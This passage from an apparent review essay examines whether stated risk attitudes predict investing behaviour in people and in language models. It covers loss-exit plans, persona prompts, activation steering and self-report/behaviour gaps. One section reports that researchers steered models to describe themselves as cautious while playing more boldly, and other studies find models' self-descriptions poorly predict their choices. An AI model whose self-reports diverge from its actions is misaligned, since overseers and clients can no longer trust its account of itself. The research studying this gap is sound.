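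Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey (2023), in *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model*, tested this in a separate laboratory experiment. Participants held an asset whose price moved randomly and on average stayed level or fell. They set an upper and a lower price limit. When the price reached either limit, the process paused and they could sell or set new limits. For the median participant, more than 70% of strategies were loss-exit, and 93% of participants revised their first strategy at least once.

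But most participants did stop before the end, and they stopped earlier when the asset was losing value faster. About 95% started when the average change was zero, compared with 60% when it was most negative. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey prefer a theory in which large contrasts between possible results attract attention. This theory also predicts a taste for positive skew, but a weaker one. People who chose positively skewed lotteries in one-off decisions were also more likely to make loss-exit plans. A researcher can therefore learn something from a single lottery choice about how a person plans to invest, even if less about whether she will follow the plan.

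### Do people want their limits to bind?

In the main experiment, 95% of people started betting when they could make a binding plan, compared with 82% when they couldn't. Heimer and colleagues interpret the difference as a demand for commitment, because some people seem to know they would not stick to a plan on their own. They ruled out some other explanations. People rated the version with a binding plan as no simpler than the other, and those who decided whether to start before setting their limits were just as willing to bet.

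The non-binding plans make this interpretation less certain. All participants in that experiment set their limits before learning whether the limits would be binding, so they had reason to take them seriously. Of those who then learned they could ignore their limits, 93% started, compared with 94% of those who could not. The researchers call this an "illusion of commitment", meaning that people overestimate how much a non-binding limit will restrain them.

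Another possibility is that making a plan encourages people to bet, whether or not the plan is binding. Someone who has just typed in a gain limit of $8 has been thinking about winning $8, and may start betting for that reason rather than because she trusts the limit to protect her. Asking people to pay for a binding limit would be a better test, since anyone who pays presumably expects to need it. According to the researchers' simulations, a player who foresees her own behaviour should pay up to 1.66 times the stake of one round, or 83 cents in the main experiment.

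Of the people who reached a limit, 81% chose to continue. Loss limits made up 70% of the limits reached, and in 56% of those cases the participant kept overriding the limit until the last flip. Here the researchers observed both each person's plan and their later choices, which they could not do in the main experiment.

Some participants probably continued because they wanted to go on playing, rather than to chase losses. If the 81% and the 70% refer to the same people, at least a third of those who reached their gain limit must also have continued. The experiment didn't let people stop before they reached a limit, so it could not show whether they would have taken small gains early, as the traders did.

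Heimer and colleagues see their results as a warning to regulators. Under the European rules known as MiFID II, advisers and portfolio managers must tell clients when their portfolio has lost 10% of its value since the start of the quarter. The researchers fear that clients will treat this notice as a loss limit, take more risk because of it and then ignore it. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because participants saw a message on a screen, while a notice from an adviser may prompt a conversation.

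### Which choice reflects what people want?

People had real money at stake both when they made binding plans and when they chose flip by flip, so economists who trust choices made for real money can't use that standard to decide which of the two an adviser should respect. The adviser also can't simply call the plan rational, because it depends on exaggerating a small chance of a large win.

To test whether people's plans or their actual choices better reflected their preferences, the researchers had 160 people start betting without a plan. After the first flip, they asked each person for the largest total gain and the largest total loss they would accept, including the result of that flip. The question was meant to make people think about where they would end up rather than whether to win back a loss. If people still wanted to continue after a loss, their behaviour in the sequential treatment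 would look like a considered preference.

People did not follow their own plans. Whether they had won or lost the first flip, they set gain limits on average two to three times as large as their loss limits. These limits resembled the plans they had made before the first flip, so Heimer and colleagues treat the plans as the better guide to what people want and the later departures as costly mistakes. In their simulations, players who fail to foresee their own behaviour typically lose the equivalent of one to two rounds' stakes.

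This is a sensible test, but it changed two things. People who stated new limits thought about final results, as the researchers intended, but the new limits were also binding. In the sequential treatment, people decided one flip at a time and could not commit to a plan. According to prospect theory, someone with 25 flips left may well like a new loss-exit plan even after a loss, and then abandon it if she can. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have asked people to think about final totals before each flip without making their answers binding.

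There is also a simpler reason to prefer the currency traders' plans. Holding a losing position with leverage of 100 to 1 can be ruinous, and the traders chose their limits before they had a loss to win back. But a plan made in advance isn't always wiser. A trader who sets a tight loss limit and then learns that the price fell because of a false report has good reason to change the limit.

### Earlier bets and plans

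Eduardo Andrade and Ganesh Iyer compared planned and actual bets in research published in 2009. Participants said how much they would bet in a second gamble if they won the first and if they lost it. About a minute later, they were reminded of their plans and then played. According to Live Science's *Study: Gamblers Who Lose Bet More*, the participants were students betting with their $15 participation fee. They planned to bet less after a loss and about the same after a win.

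Of the people who lost, 40% departed from their plan, and 90% of those (about 36% of all losers) bet more than they had intended. The winners kept to their plans. Andrade's explanation was that people who feel bad after a loss overreact, which they don't foresee when they are calm.

*Sequential Betting Behavior* (Islam, Claro and Andrade, 2014) describes the same lopsided pattern in earlier research on individuals, who tend to exceed their plans after a loss but not after a gain. Heimer and colleagues found the same behavior after losses, but their participants and the traders also stopped too early when they were winning. The difference may arise because a game of two bets gives a winner little opportunity to stop early.

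People don't always plan to stop after losses. Heimer and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people planned to bet more after a loss than after a gain. Everyone in that experiment had to take the first bet, so it included people who would not have chosen to gamble and had no plan that made the gamble attractive.

### Losses on paper and losses on the account statement

In some experiments people take more risk after losing, and in others they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, reconciles these results by separating paper losses from realised ones. An investor has a paper loss while she still owns a stock that has fallen, and realises it when she sells. Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss, but avoided risk after a realised loss of the same size.

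The difference fits the example with three flips. As long as the game continues, a player who is behind can still get back to zero. Once she has paid for her loss, she starts again from a new zero, and a further loss counts as a new loss rather than a slight increase in the old one. In both the coin-flip experiments and the broker's records, losses stayed on paper until the person stopped, so Imas's finding would lead us to expect loss-chasing in both.

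This also helps explain why the German investors in the experiment by Bachmann and colleagues cut back after bad results. They had no open position with which to recover the loss.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021), in *Closing a mental account*, extended the test to gains. As with losses, people took less risk after a realised gain than after a paper gain, but only when the lottery had positive skew. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, studied gambles with negative skew, which carry a small chance of a large loss. People took more risk after gains and less after losses, and realising the result made little difference. People therefore seem to chase losses only when a bet offers a good chance of recovery.

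Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that realisation matters. *Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* uses mutual funds that closed and returned investors' money, which forced investors to realise their gains or losses. Whether they had gained or lost affected how readily they reinvested, and taxes and ordinary rebalancing could not explain the effect.

### From a losing position to a falling market

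People may hold a single losing position for too long and still sell everything in a crash, because a crash differs from a losing bet in several ways. This could explain why survey respondents who say they would sell after a 20% fall, and households that make panic sales, seem to have the opposite problem to the currency traders.

Losing one coin flip gives no reason to expect to lose the next. A crash, however, often makes the market seem riskier, and nearly all participants in the simulated Spanish market tended to reduce their stock holdings after a fall, although their losses were only on paper. People who believe that prices will keep falling no longer see holding on as an even chance of recovery.

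The skew may also differ. Stock markets tend to rise gradually and fall suddenly, so the returns on a broad fund are skewed more like Nielsen's gambles than like a lottery ticket. A single stock or a leveraged currency bet is more likely to offer the occasional large win that attracts people to loss-exit plans. If so, people would be more inclined to chase a loss on one stock than on the whole market.

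The amount at stake also matters, because someone who sells after her pension falls 30% may be protecting her ability to pay her bills, whatever her attitude to risk. The traders chose to make highly leveraged bets lasting a few hours, and most people saving for retirement would never open an account for such bets.

Finally, how a person can break a plan depends on what the plan is. A trader who intends to sell after a small loss can break her plan by holding, while a long-term investor who intends to hold whatever happens can break hers only by selling.

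The wording of the decline question therefore matters. The typical bank version is about a diversified portfolio, while the Canadian version is about an investment the client owns. A client could truthfully answer "hold" to the first because she expects the market to recover, and "sell" to the second because she likes to cut her losses on individual stocks. If she is like the traders, she will probably keep a losing stock longer than she says, but nobody has yet tested whether such a client would keep the portfolio.

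## Do language models invest as their stated risk attitude suggests?

Language models can fill in the same risk questionnaires as people, and a firm may use the answers to predict how a model will invest. Developers also tell models to act as cautious or bold investors, then have them recommend portfolios or trade in simulated markets. Both practices assume that what a model writes about risk matches what it chooses. People often depart from their stated attitudes and plans, and models may do so too, though probably for different reasons.

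### How models fill in an investor questionnaire

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three older models each fill in a seven-question form from the broker Charles Schwab 100 times. Two questions ask about the time horizon, and the other five produce a risk score. One of those five is a decline question with the same four options as the Canadian form. The default prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor", and other versions described a persona, meaning an imagined investor with particular characteristics. The table shows the average risk scores.

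| Investor described in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

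By default, GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive and the other two as moderate. Gemini's answers hardly varied over the 100 attempts, while GPT-4o's varied most. All three models followed the personas closely, so a developer who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that one sentence is enough to set a model's risk tolerance.

However, the scores reflect more than risk tolerance. In every model, an investor with no experience scored lower than one described as risk-averse, partly because the form asks about investment knowledge and past holdings. The personas also changed the time horizon inconsistently. Asking for a risk-seeking investor cut Gemini's time score from 18 to 10, but GPT-4o's time score was higher for risk-seeking investors than for risk-averse ones. Even the default answers describe an imagined person, since a model has no savings or investment history. Cho and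 colleagues did not have the models invest, so the scores show only that the models can describe different kinds of investor.

### Early evidence that labels and bets agree

An earlier comparison, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), did include bets. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng asked 30 models 180 times each whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as investors. They then asked each model 100 times how much of $10 it would put into an asset that was equally likely to double the money or lose it all. The models' average bets ranged from $0.71 to the full $10.

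Models that labelled themselves risk-loving bet $1.55 more than the others. The gap grew to about $16 when the models had $100 and $59 when they had $500, and the models' ranking stayed broadly similar. The labels therefore partly matched the bets, although no real money was at stake.

The bet is a poor test of how cautious a model is. Like the coin flips that Heimer and colleagues offered, it is fair, so a risk-averse investor should refuse it and a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer one amount to another. Even the most cautious model bet more than a risk-averse investor should.

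Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb. Afterwards, the model called itself risk-averse in 98% of its answers and bet less. When dividing an investment between a stock fund and government bonds, it also moved money from the fund to the bonds. Telling it to be risk-loving did not fully undo the change. Training can therefore shift a model's self-description and its investments together, even when the examples are unrelated to investing.

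### Risk aversion or arithmetic?

If a model has no consistent way of choosing between risks, its self-report has nothing to predict. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this by having twelve models choose between portfolios with stated average returns and standard deviations. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers scored each portfolio as

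V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. They estimated the β that best fitted each model's choices. It was positive for all twelve, but the highest was nearly four times the lowest.

Suppose one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. With the lowest estimate of risk aversion (0.0031, for Qwen 3 8B), the portfolios score 4.6 and 6.9, so the model should choose the riskier one. With the highest (0.0114, for Ministral 3 8B), they score 3.6 and −1.4, so the model should choose the safer one. Two developers who gave these models the same instructions could therefore end up with very different portfolios.

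The models nearly always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their choices across three portfolios were rarely inconsistent. But when the two options were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than the other two also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position by averaging over both orders, but a firm that asks a model only once can't do that.

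Models that reason before answering may not show a risk attitude in simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 as worth about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral when amounts are in whole tokens. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the options together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make it easier to calculate the average payoff. The researchers suspect that newer models look consistent because they do this calculation, not because they have a stable attitude to risk.

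Fish and colleagues ran into the same problem with lotteries for $10, which many models solved as arithmetic exercises. The models' choices differed only at stakes of $1,000 or more. Given a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a certain $30,000, Grok 4.20 chose the gamble, which is worth $100,000 on average. Claude Opus 5 chose the certain payment, noting that the user could not repeat the gamble often enough to get the average.

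Choices also depend on the stakes and on who benefits. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up for certainty rose from about 5% to about 15%. Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a person. The difference was larger for Kimi K3 (9.6 and 7.8), while GPT-5.6 valued the gamble the same in both cases.

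Models that had been close to risk-neutral became cautious in an investment scenario. The prompt described a teachers' pension fund and a choice between a sure annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 all gave up a large part of the average return for certainty. In one answer, Opus 5 calculated that the risky fund had the higher average, but explained that it chose the safe one because the pensions were a fixed promise and a shortfall would hurt retirees. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, a model's written explanation doesn't always give the real cause of its choice. But if this one is accurate, the model was applying a view about how pension funds should invest that a questionnaire about its own willingness to take risks would not have revealed.

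### When a cautious persona places a larger order

Personas that work on a questionnaire may work less well in a market. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, tested this in a pilot study with two market simulators, StockAgent and TwinMarket, in which a language model plays the investors. They kept the market information and each investor's holdings fixed and varied only the prompt's description of risk tolerance, in five steps from very bold to very cautious. They tested investors who look for undervalued stocks, investors who follow trends and "noise" investors who react to sentiment. The model, Qwen3-8B, made ten decisions with each description.

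Orders generally became smaller as the descriptions became more cautious. But in five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, at least one step towards caution led to larger orders. For example, StockAgent's value investors' orders averaged 0.26% of their wealth with the second most cautious description and 2.10% with the most cautious one.

With so few decisions, chance could explain some of these reversals. If nine orders were each worth 0.26% of wealth, a single order of about 19% would raise the average to 2.10%. The researchers also counted purchases and sales in the same way, so an investor who became more cautious and sold a large holding would appear to have moved in the wrong direction. A better test would measure how much stock the investor held after the trade.

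When Cao and colleagues reworded a description without changing its meaning, the trades differed by more than the threshold they had set for random variation in 44% of comparisons. A developer who tests one wording of "cautious" can't assume that another will produce the same trades.

*AlphaAgents* (2025) also found that personas affect investment choices, but unevenly. A model told to be risk-averse recommended selling a company's stock because the price was volatile, but it recommended buying when told to be risk-neutral. Its output was almost the same when it was told to be risk-seeking as when it was told to be risk-neutral, so the researchers dropped the risk-seeking persona. On the Schwab form, changing the persona from risk-neutral to risk-seeking had raised the risk score by 16 to 17 points. The models and tasks differ, but these results suggest that changing a persona can affect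 questionnaire answers a lot and recommendations hardly at all.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) tested how GPT-5.5 responds to different requested levels of risk aversion, using choices such as one between a technology startup and a municipal bond fund. As the requested level changed, the probability of choosing the safer option jumped abruptly instead of rising gradually. An instruction to be slightly more cautious may therefore have no effect, or may reverse the decision.

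### Changing the model from the inside

Prompting alone doesn't show why a model's stated risk attitude and its choices differ, because a questionnaire and a trading task give the model different text. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, avoided this problem by making the same change to the model's internal calculations while it answered a questionnaire and, in a separate session, while it played a game of risk.

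A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. To find a direction for boldness, researchers can give the model bold and cautious texts, average the activations for each kind and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average for bold texts − average for cautious texts.

The result is another list of numbers. While the model works on a new task, they add a multiple of this list to its activations in some of the middle layers:

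new activations = old activations + strength × direction.

If the direction captures boldness, adding it to the model's activations should make the model bolder, and subtracting it should make the model more cautious. This method is called activation steering. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) had already used it with directions based on a model's own responses to gambles.

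Kocielnik and colleagues used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All four have openly available internals, which steering requires. The games were the Columbia Card Task and the balloon task. One questionnaire asked about willingness to do risky things, and the other measured the Big Five, five broad personality traits that include extraversion. The researchers built directions from three kinds of source:

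- **Trait descriptions** portray a person, for example as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure", or give a Big Five profile that never mentions risk.
- **Task instructions** tell the model what to do in a particular game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible".
- **The model's own choices** involve no description of boldness. The researchers compared activations in situations where the model tended to take many cards or pumps with those where it took few.

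Adding any large list of numbers can disturb a model, so the researchers also tried random directions of the same size and counted an effect only if it exceeded the average random effect by more than 3.5 standard deviations. Each test in the table combines one way of building a direction, one model and one game or questionnaire.

| Source of the direction | Changed choices in games | Changed questionnaire answers |
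|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | weak and inconsistent |

A direction built from descriptions of a risk-taker made the models describe themselves as bolder, but it did not make them play more boldly, even at up to eight times the strength. Directions built from the models' own choices had by far the largest effect on play but little effect on self-reports.

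These results weaken the idea that a single internal setting for risk tolerance determines both what a model says about its risk attitude and what it chooses. The directions that changed its answers were also nearly unrelated to those that changed its choices. When the researchers removed the part of each behavioural direction that overlapped with the self-report directions, it kept 92% to 97% of its effect.

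The directions from the models' own choices may not represent risk tolerance either. A model presumably turns more cards when the deck looks favourable, so the direction could make the deck look better rather than make the model more willing to take risks. In human terms, it would change beliefs rather than preferences. That would help explain why these directions kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

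### A shortcut in the instructions

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, because they changed both answers and play. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible calls for a large number as well as boldness. A model that simply gave larger numbers would also flip more cards and pump the balloon more often.

To test for this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve further directions for shortcuts such as choosing large quantities, repeating the wording of the task or agreeing with questionnaire items. They removed from each steering direction the part that overlapped with these shortcut directions. Task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on play (95% interval 18% to 47%), and most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues. The remaining effect could no longer be distinguished from that of random directions, even at higher strengths.

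The correction may remove too much. Taking more risk in these games means choosing a larger number, so removing everything related to quantity could also remove some genuine risk-taking. But directions from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same correction, so the correction doesn't eliminate every influence on play.

The researchers could even make a model describe itself as cautious while it played more boldly. They combined a direction that affected play with one that affected self-reports. When both pointed towards boldness or both towards caution, answers and play moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, answers and play moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A developer could do this, but an ordinary user could not, because it requires access to the model's internals.

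Each choice was a single decision in a short game, not an investment, which would require forming forecasts and reacting to earlier results. Larger models' choices may also match their self-descriptions more closely.

### Do self-reports predict a model's advice?

The best evidence of a connection between models' stated risk attitudes and their behavior comes from advice rather than games. Fish and colleagues tested 54 models and kept the 29 that could do the tasks and gave reasonably consistent answers. These models answered 30 survey questions about activities such as skydiving on a scale from 1 to 7. They also gave advice on 508 dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, and another model judged which responses were riskier.

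Models with bolder survey answers gave riskier advice, but their lottery choices did not predict the advice. A model that scored one point higher on the survey was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. The relationship was stronger when models reasoned more before answering, and five newer models roughly fit the pattern. When people wrote advice for others, however, their survey answers did not predict how risky the advice was.

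Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. He wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, so that a poor result could not be due to questions designed for humans. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. He then had 151 people rate a sample of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

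The models' self-reports and people's ratings of them had an average correlation of only 0.09 across five traits, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, the trait closest to caution, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of three AI judges, so they weren't just noise. Only wordiness had a sizeable correlation between self-reports and human ratings, at 0.40, and even that was uncertain with so few models.

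*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into more than 2,000 situations in which a user asks for advice. The 25 models tested often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions. The models' self-reports again predicted their advice poorly.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Fish and colleagues asked about risk and then measured how risky the advice was, while the other two studies covered broader traits. Fish and colleagues also excluded the least consistent models, which should strengthen any relationship. Their use of an AI judge may also contribute, because Contreras found that self-reports of one trait, responsiveness, agreed better with AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). But the judge can't be the whole explanation, because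 the survey also predicted the models' choices between a bold and a cautious reply written in advance, which required no judge.

Advice may also be closer to self-description than a bet is, since advice and self-description are both written answers to questions about how someone should live. That would explain why survey answers predicted advice but not lottery choices, and why trait descriptions changed questionnaire answers but not choices in games. The results on advice are more relevant to a firm whose model recommends portfolios in conversation, and offer little reassurance that a model placing orders itself will follow its stated risk attitude.

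### The format changes the gap

The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the values they favoured in concrete dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement varied widely. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, agreement rose for many models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

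When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The researchers left these answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many neutral answers that few choices remained to compare. A low correlation in this version therefore doesn't mean the models acted against their stated values.

The study was about values rather than money, but investor questionnaires have the same problem. On the Schwab form, a model has to choose between selling, holding and buying after a loss, although a sensible answer might depend on when the investor needs the money. A forced answer can make a weak preference look firm, and a later trade can then seem to contradict it.

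Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. So reminding a model of its questionnaire answers before it trades may not make it follow them.

### Where the comparison with people holds

People's self-reports share a general factor that risk tasks barely reflect. Models' survey answers also agree with one another better than with their lottery choices, but the causes can differ. People who rate their risk tolerance mostly recall what they have done. A model has no career, savings or losses to recall, and its answer to a decline question comes from what it learned from text and from its training as an assistant.

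Training on choices may be the closest equivalent to experience for a language model. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research in which models fine-tuned on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. Such a model's self-report would reflect something about its past behaviour, as a person's does, but the model would not have lost money or worried about paying the rent.

The human gap also concerns differences between people, not how one person responds to different instructions. Contreras and Fish and colleagues made the equivalent comparison between models, but they had 25 and 29 models instead of thousands of people, and several came from the same developer and probably had similar training. Cao and colleagues instead compared one model with itself under different instructions, which is more like asking an actor to play five investors. The two comparisons can give different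 answers. Every model might trade less when told to be cautious, even if the models' default self-reports did not predict which of them trades most.

Researchers cannot pay a model either. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine how much computing power they got, how strongly someone would steer their behaviour or how much money a user received. Of the 20 reliable changes, 18 were towards caution. People also become more cautious when large stakes are real, but the models' stakes were only described in the prompt, so the experiment is closer to a hypothetical choice than to a paid one.

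Models are easier to test repeatedly than people because they don't remember their earlier answers in a new conversation. A researcher could ask a model the decline question, follow it with a simulated crash, and repeat both hundreds of times. None of these experiments did this, and the comparison is still missing for people too. Until someone tests models this way, a model's answer to the decline question is a poor basis for trusting it with a portfolio in a crash.

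## Which measure should an adviser or an AI agent act on?

An adviser has to choose a portfolio before anyone knows whether a client's answer about a market fall predicts what she will do when the market falls. If her questionnaire answers, her plan and her trades suggest different portfolios, the adviser must follow one of them or find a compromise.

Suppose a client has $200,000 in retirement savings. Her questionnaire implies a risk aversion of 2, and her choices in a paid task imply 6. The economist Robert Merton worked out in 1969 what such numbers mean for a portfolio. In his model, an investor with constant relative risk aversion who can rebalance at any time values a portfolio at

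value = w × premium − (r/2) × w² × variance,

where w is the share in stocks and the premium is the expected return on stocks minus the return on cash. The value is the guaranteed return above cash that she would find equally good. The first term grows in step with w and the second with its square, so beyond some point more stocks add more risk than they are worth to her. At the best share, the slope (premium − r × w × variance) is zero. Solving for w gives the portfolio formula from the earlier examples, the premium divided by r times the variance. Economists call the result the Merton share. With the same 5% premium and 18% standard deviation as before, the client's two numbers and their midpoint give these portfolios.

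| Risk aversion (r) | Share in stocks | Loss on $200,000 if stocks fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | $46,300 |
| 4 | 39% | $23,100 |
| 6 | 26% | $15,400 |

Giving her too much risk costs her more than giving her too little. If her true r is 6 and she gets the 77% portfolio, its value to her is −1.9% a year instead of +0.6%, which costs her the equivalent of about $5,100 a year. If her true r is 2 and she gets the 26% portfolio, the value falls from 1.9% to 1.1%, which costs her about $1,700 a year. An adviser who is unsure of her r therefore has some reason to lean towards caution.

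### When averaging makes sense

Averaging the questionnaire and task results makes little sense unless both are noisy measures of the same trait. The result also depends on which quantity is averaged, since averaging the two values of r gives 39% in stocks, while averaging the two portfolios gives 51%.

If both measures are noisy estimates of the same r, the adviser should give more weight to the less noisy one. In the large meta-analysis, the average reliability was 0.61 for self-reports and 0.25 for tasks. If each measure equals the true r plus an independent error, the error variance is (1 − reliability)/reliability times the variance of the true values, or 0.64 times for the questionnaire and 3 times for the task. Weighting each measure by the inverse of its error variance gives the questionnaire 82% of the weight and the task 18%. The estimate of r is then 2.7, and the client should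 hold 57% in stocks.

Now suppose both measures are perfectly accurate, but the questionnaire captures her attitude to risk with her savings, while the task captures her attitude to small bets with an experimenter's money. Her r is then 2 for one and 6 for the other, so the average is wrong for both, and repeating the measurements would not reduce the difference.

The evidence is closer to this second case, since the gap between the Dutch workers' task results and their self-ratings remained large after correction for noise. Their lottery choices also poorly predicted whether they had investments, except among those who fully understood the task. So the adviser should give the 6 little weight unless the client clearly understood the task.

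An adviser who can't tell which number applies to the pension may still hedge by weighting each number by the chance that it applies, rather than by its reliability. If there is a one-in-four chance that 6 is right, the best portfolio is the one for r = 3, with 51% in stocks. The hedge should be temporary, because a conversation may reveal which number applies.

Some of the gap between an r of 2 and an r of 6 may come from how the client's answers were converted into r. The questionnaire produces a score, which implies an r of 2 only because the firm has assigned a 77% portfolio to that score. The r from a task depends on which task the adviser used and on how much of her other wealth the client had in mind.

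### Statement, action or plan

The case for acting on a client's considered statement is that only she can say what risks she is willing to bear. She makes the statement calmly, thinking about her whole life, and nobody else has the right to correct it.

But a sincere answer can rest on a false belief. A 30-year-old might refuse all financial risk because she thinks broad stock funds regularly become worthless. An adviser who follows her answer would keep her pension in cash for 35 years because of a danger she has badly overestimated. She has said what she would want if stocks were that risky, so the adviser still doesn't know what she would want given their actual risk.

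Supporters of observed choices reply that people can't predict their own feelings. In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) argue that a question about a large loss is unlikely to capture emotions that appear only when the investor actually loses money. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which investors' scores on six standard questionnaires correlated only weakly. A sale, by contrast, has real consequences for the client.

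This argument fails when someone chooses in a panic or by mistake. A client who sells everything in the worst week of a crash and asks on Monday to buy back in has not shown that she prefers cash. Typing 80% instead of 8% doesn't reveal a preference either.

A plan that the client binds herself to seems to avoid both problems. She makes it calmly, as she would when stating her risk attitude, but it covers a specific event and has real consequences. It can also protect her from a reaction she expects to regret. In the coin-flip experiments, people often abandoned non-binding limits, and the researchers' welfare test favoured the original plans, though not conclusively.

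However, a binding plan still applies when her circumstances change. Suppose she commits to holding 77% in stocks for ten years and loses her job in the third year, just after a crash. She must then keep money she needs for rent in stocks. She did not consider this risk when she signed, because she had a salary then.

So the adviser should act on the decision the client stands by after learning the relevant facts and seeing where her answers and actions conflict. The cautious 30-year-old should see how stock funds have performed and then answer again. The night-time seller should get a chance to confirm her order, and the client who lost her job should be able to reopen her plan.

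An adviser can wrongly dismiss any unwelcome decision as uninformed or emotional. A client who has seen the figures and still wants no stocks has made an informed decision, even if the adviser thinks she is wrong. The adviser may tell her what her caution will probably cost, but shouldn't quietly buy stocks for her.

### Asking again or acting

Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, face this problem with thousands of clients and talk little with them. Most have relied on fixed questionnaires. According to Alsabah and colleagues, the American firm Wealthfront asked clients how they would react to a market decline and whether they cared more about gains, losses or both, then combined the answers with facts such as income and years to retirement.

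Another method, used by Chen and Liu (2024) in *A Robo-Advisor System*, has clients make eight choices, each between two lotteries, such as ¥800 for certain or a 0.1% chance of ¥1 million. The program keeps every concave utility curve that fits the answers, rather than assuming a formula with a single r. It then selects one curve and uses it to find the portfolio with the highest expected utility on past returns.

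Many curves can fit a person's eight answers. Chen and Liu tested the system on 60 people and scored their risk aversion from 0 (neutral) to 1 (extreme). The average score was about 0.01 when the program selected the lowest curve that fitted each person's answers, and about 0.89 when it selected the highest. A middle curve gave an average of 0.45, but that figure depends more on the programmer's choice of curve than on the clients' answers. All the lotteries offer either a gain or nothing, so the answers contain no direct information about losses.

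Asking more questions would narrow the range. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a robo-adviser that stores a client's earlier answers and uses them to generate a new comparison at each visit. This spreads the questions over time, but the program treats answers from different years as evidence of one unchanging utility function.

Alsabah and colleagues instead have the program learn from the portfolios that clients choose. Each month it can either ask the client to pick a portfolio or pick one itself. Asking provides information but costs her time, while acting saves time but relies on an old estimate. The client's reward in a given month is

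- the value of the portfolio she picks, minus the cost of her time, if the program asks
- the value of the portfolio the program picks, if it acts.

The program works out the risk aversion implied by each of the investor's choices and averages the results. After a set number of choices, it invests without further input from her. It makes separate estimates for calm, normal and turbulent markets, because the researchers allow for her attitude to risk changing with the market.

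They put the cost of asking at about $30, the value of an hour of an American's time, for an average account of $37,500. Suppose a client's r is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and the program assumes it is 4. Using their figures in Merton's formula, the wrong portfolio costs her the equivalent of 0.48% a year if her r is 2 and 0.16% if it is 6. The average is 0.32%, or $120 a year on this account. A question that reveals her r would therefore recover its cost in three months, though one that barely changes the estimate may never do so.

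In simulations with only five questions per type of market, the program came close to the results of an adviser who knew the client's preferences from the start, and did so within two years. The mathematical guarantee is far more demanding. One of their formulas puts the number of choices needed to identify the right value at no more than

1 + 4s² / (δg²),

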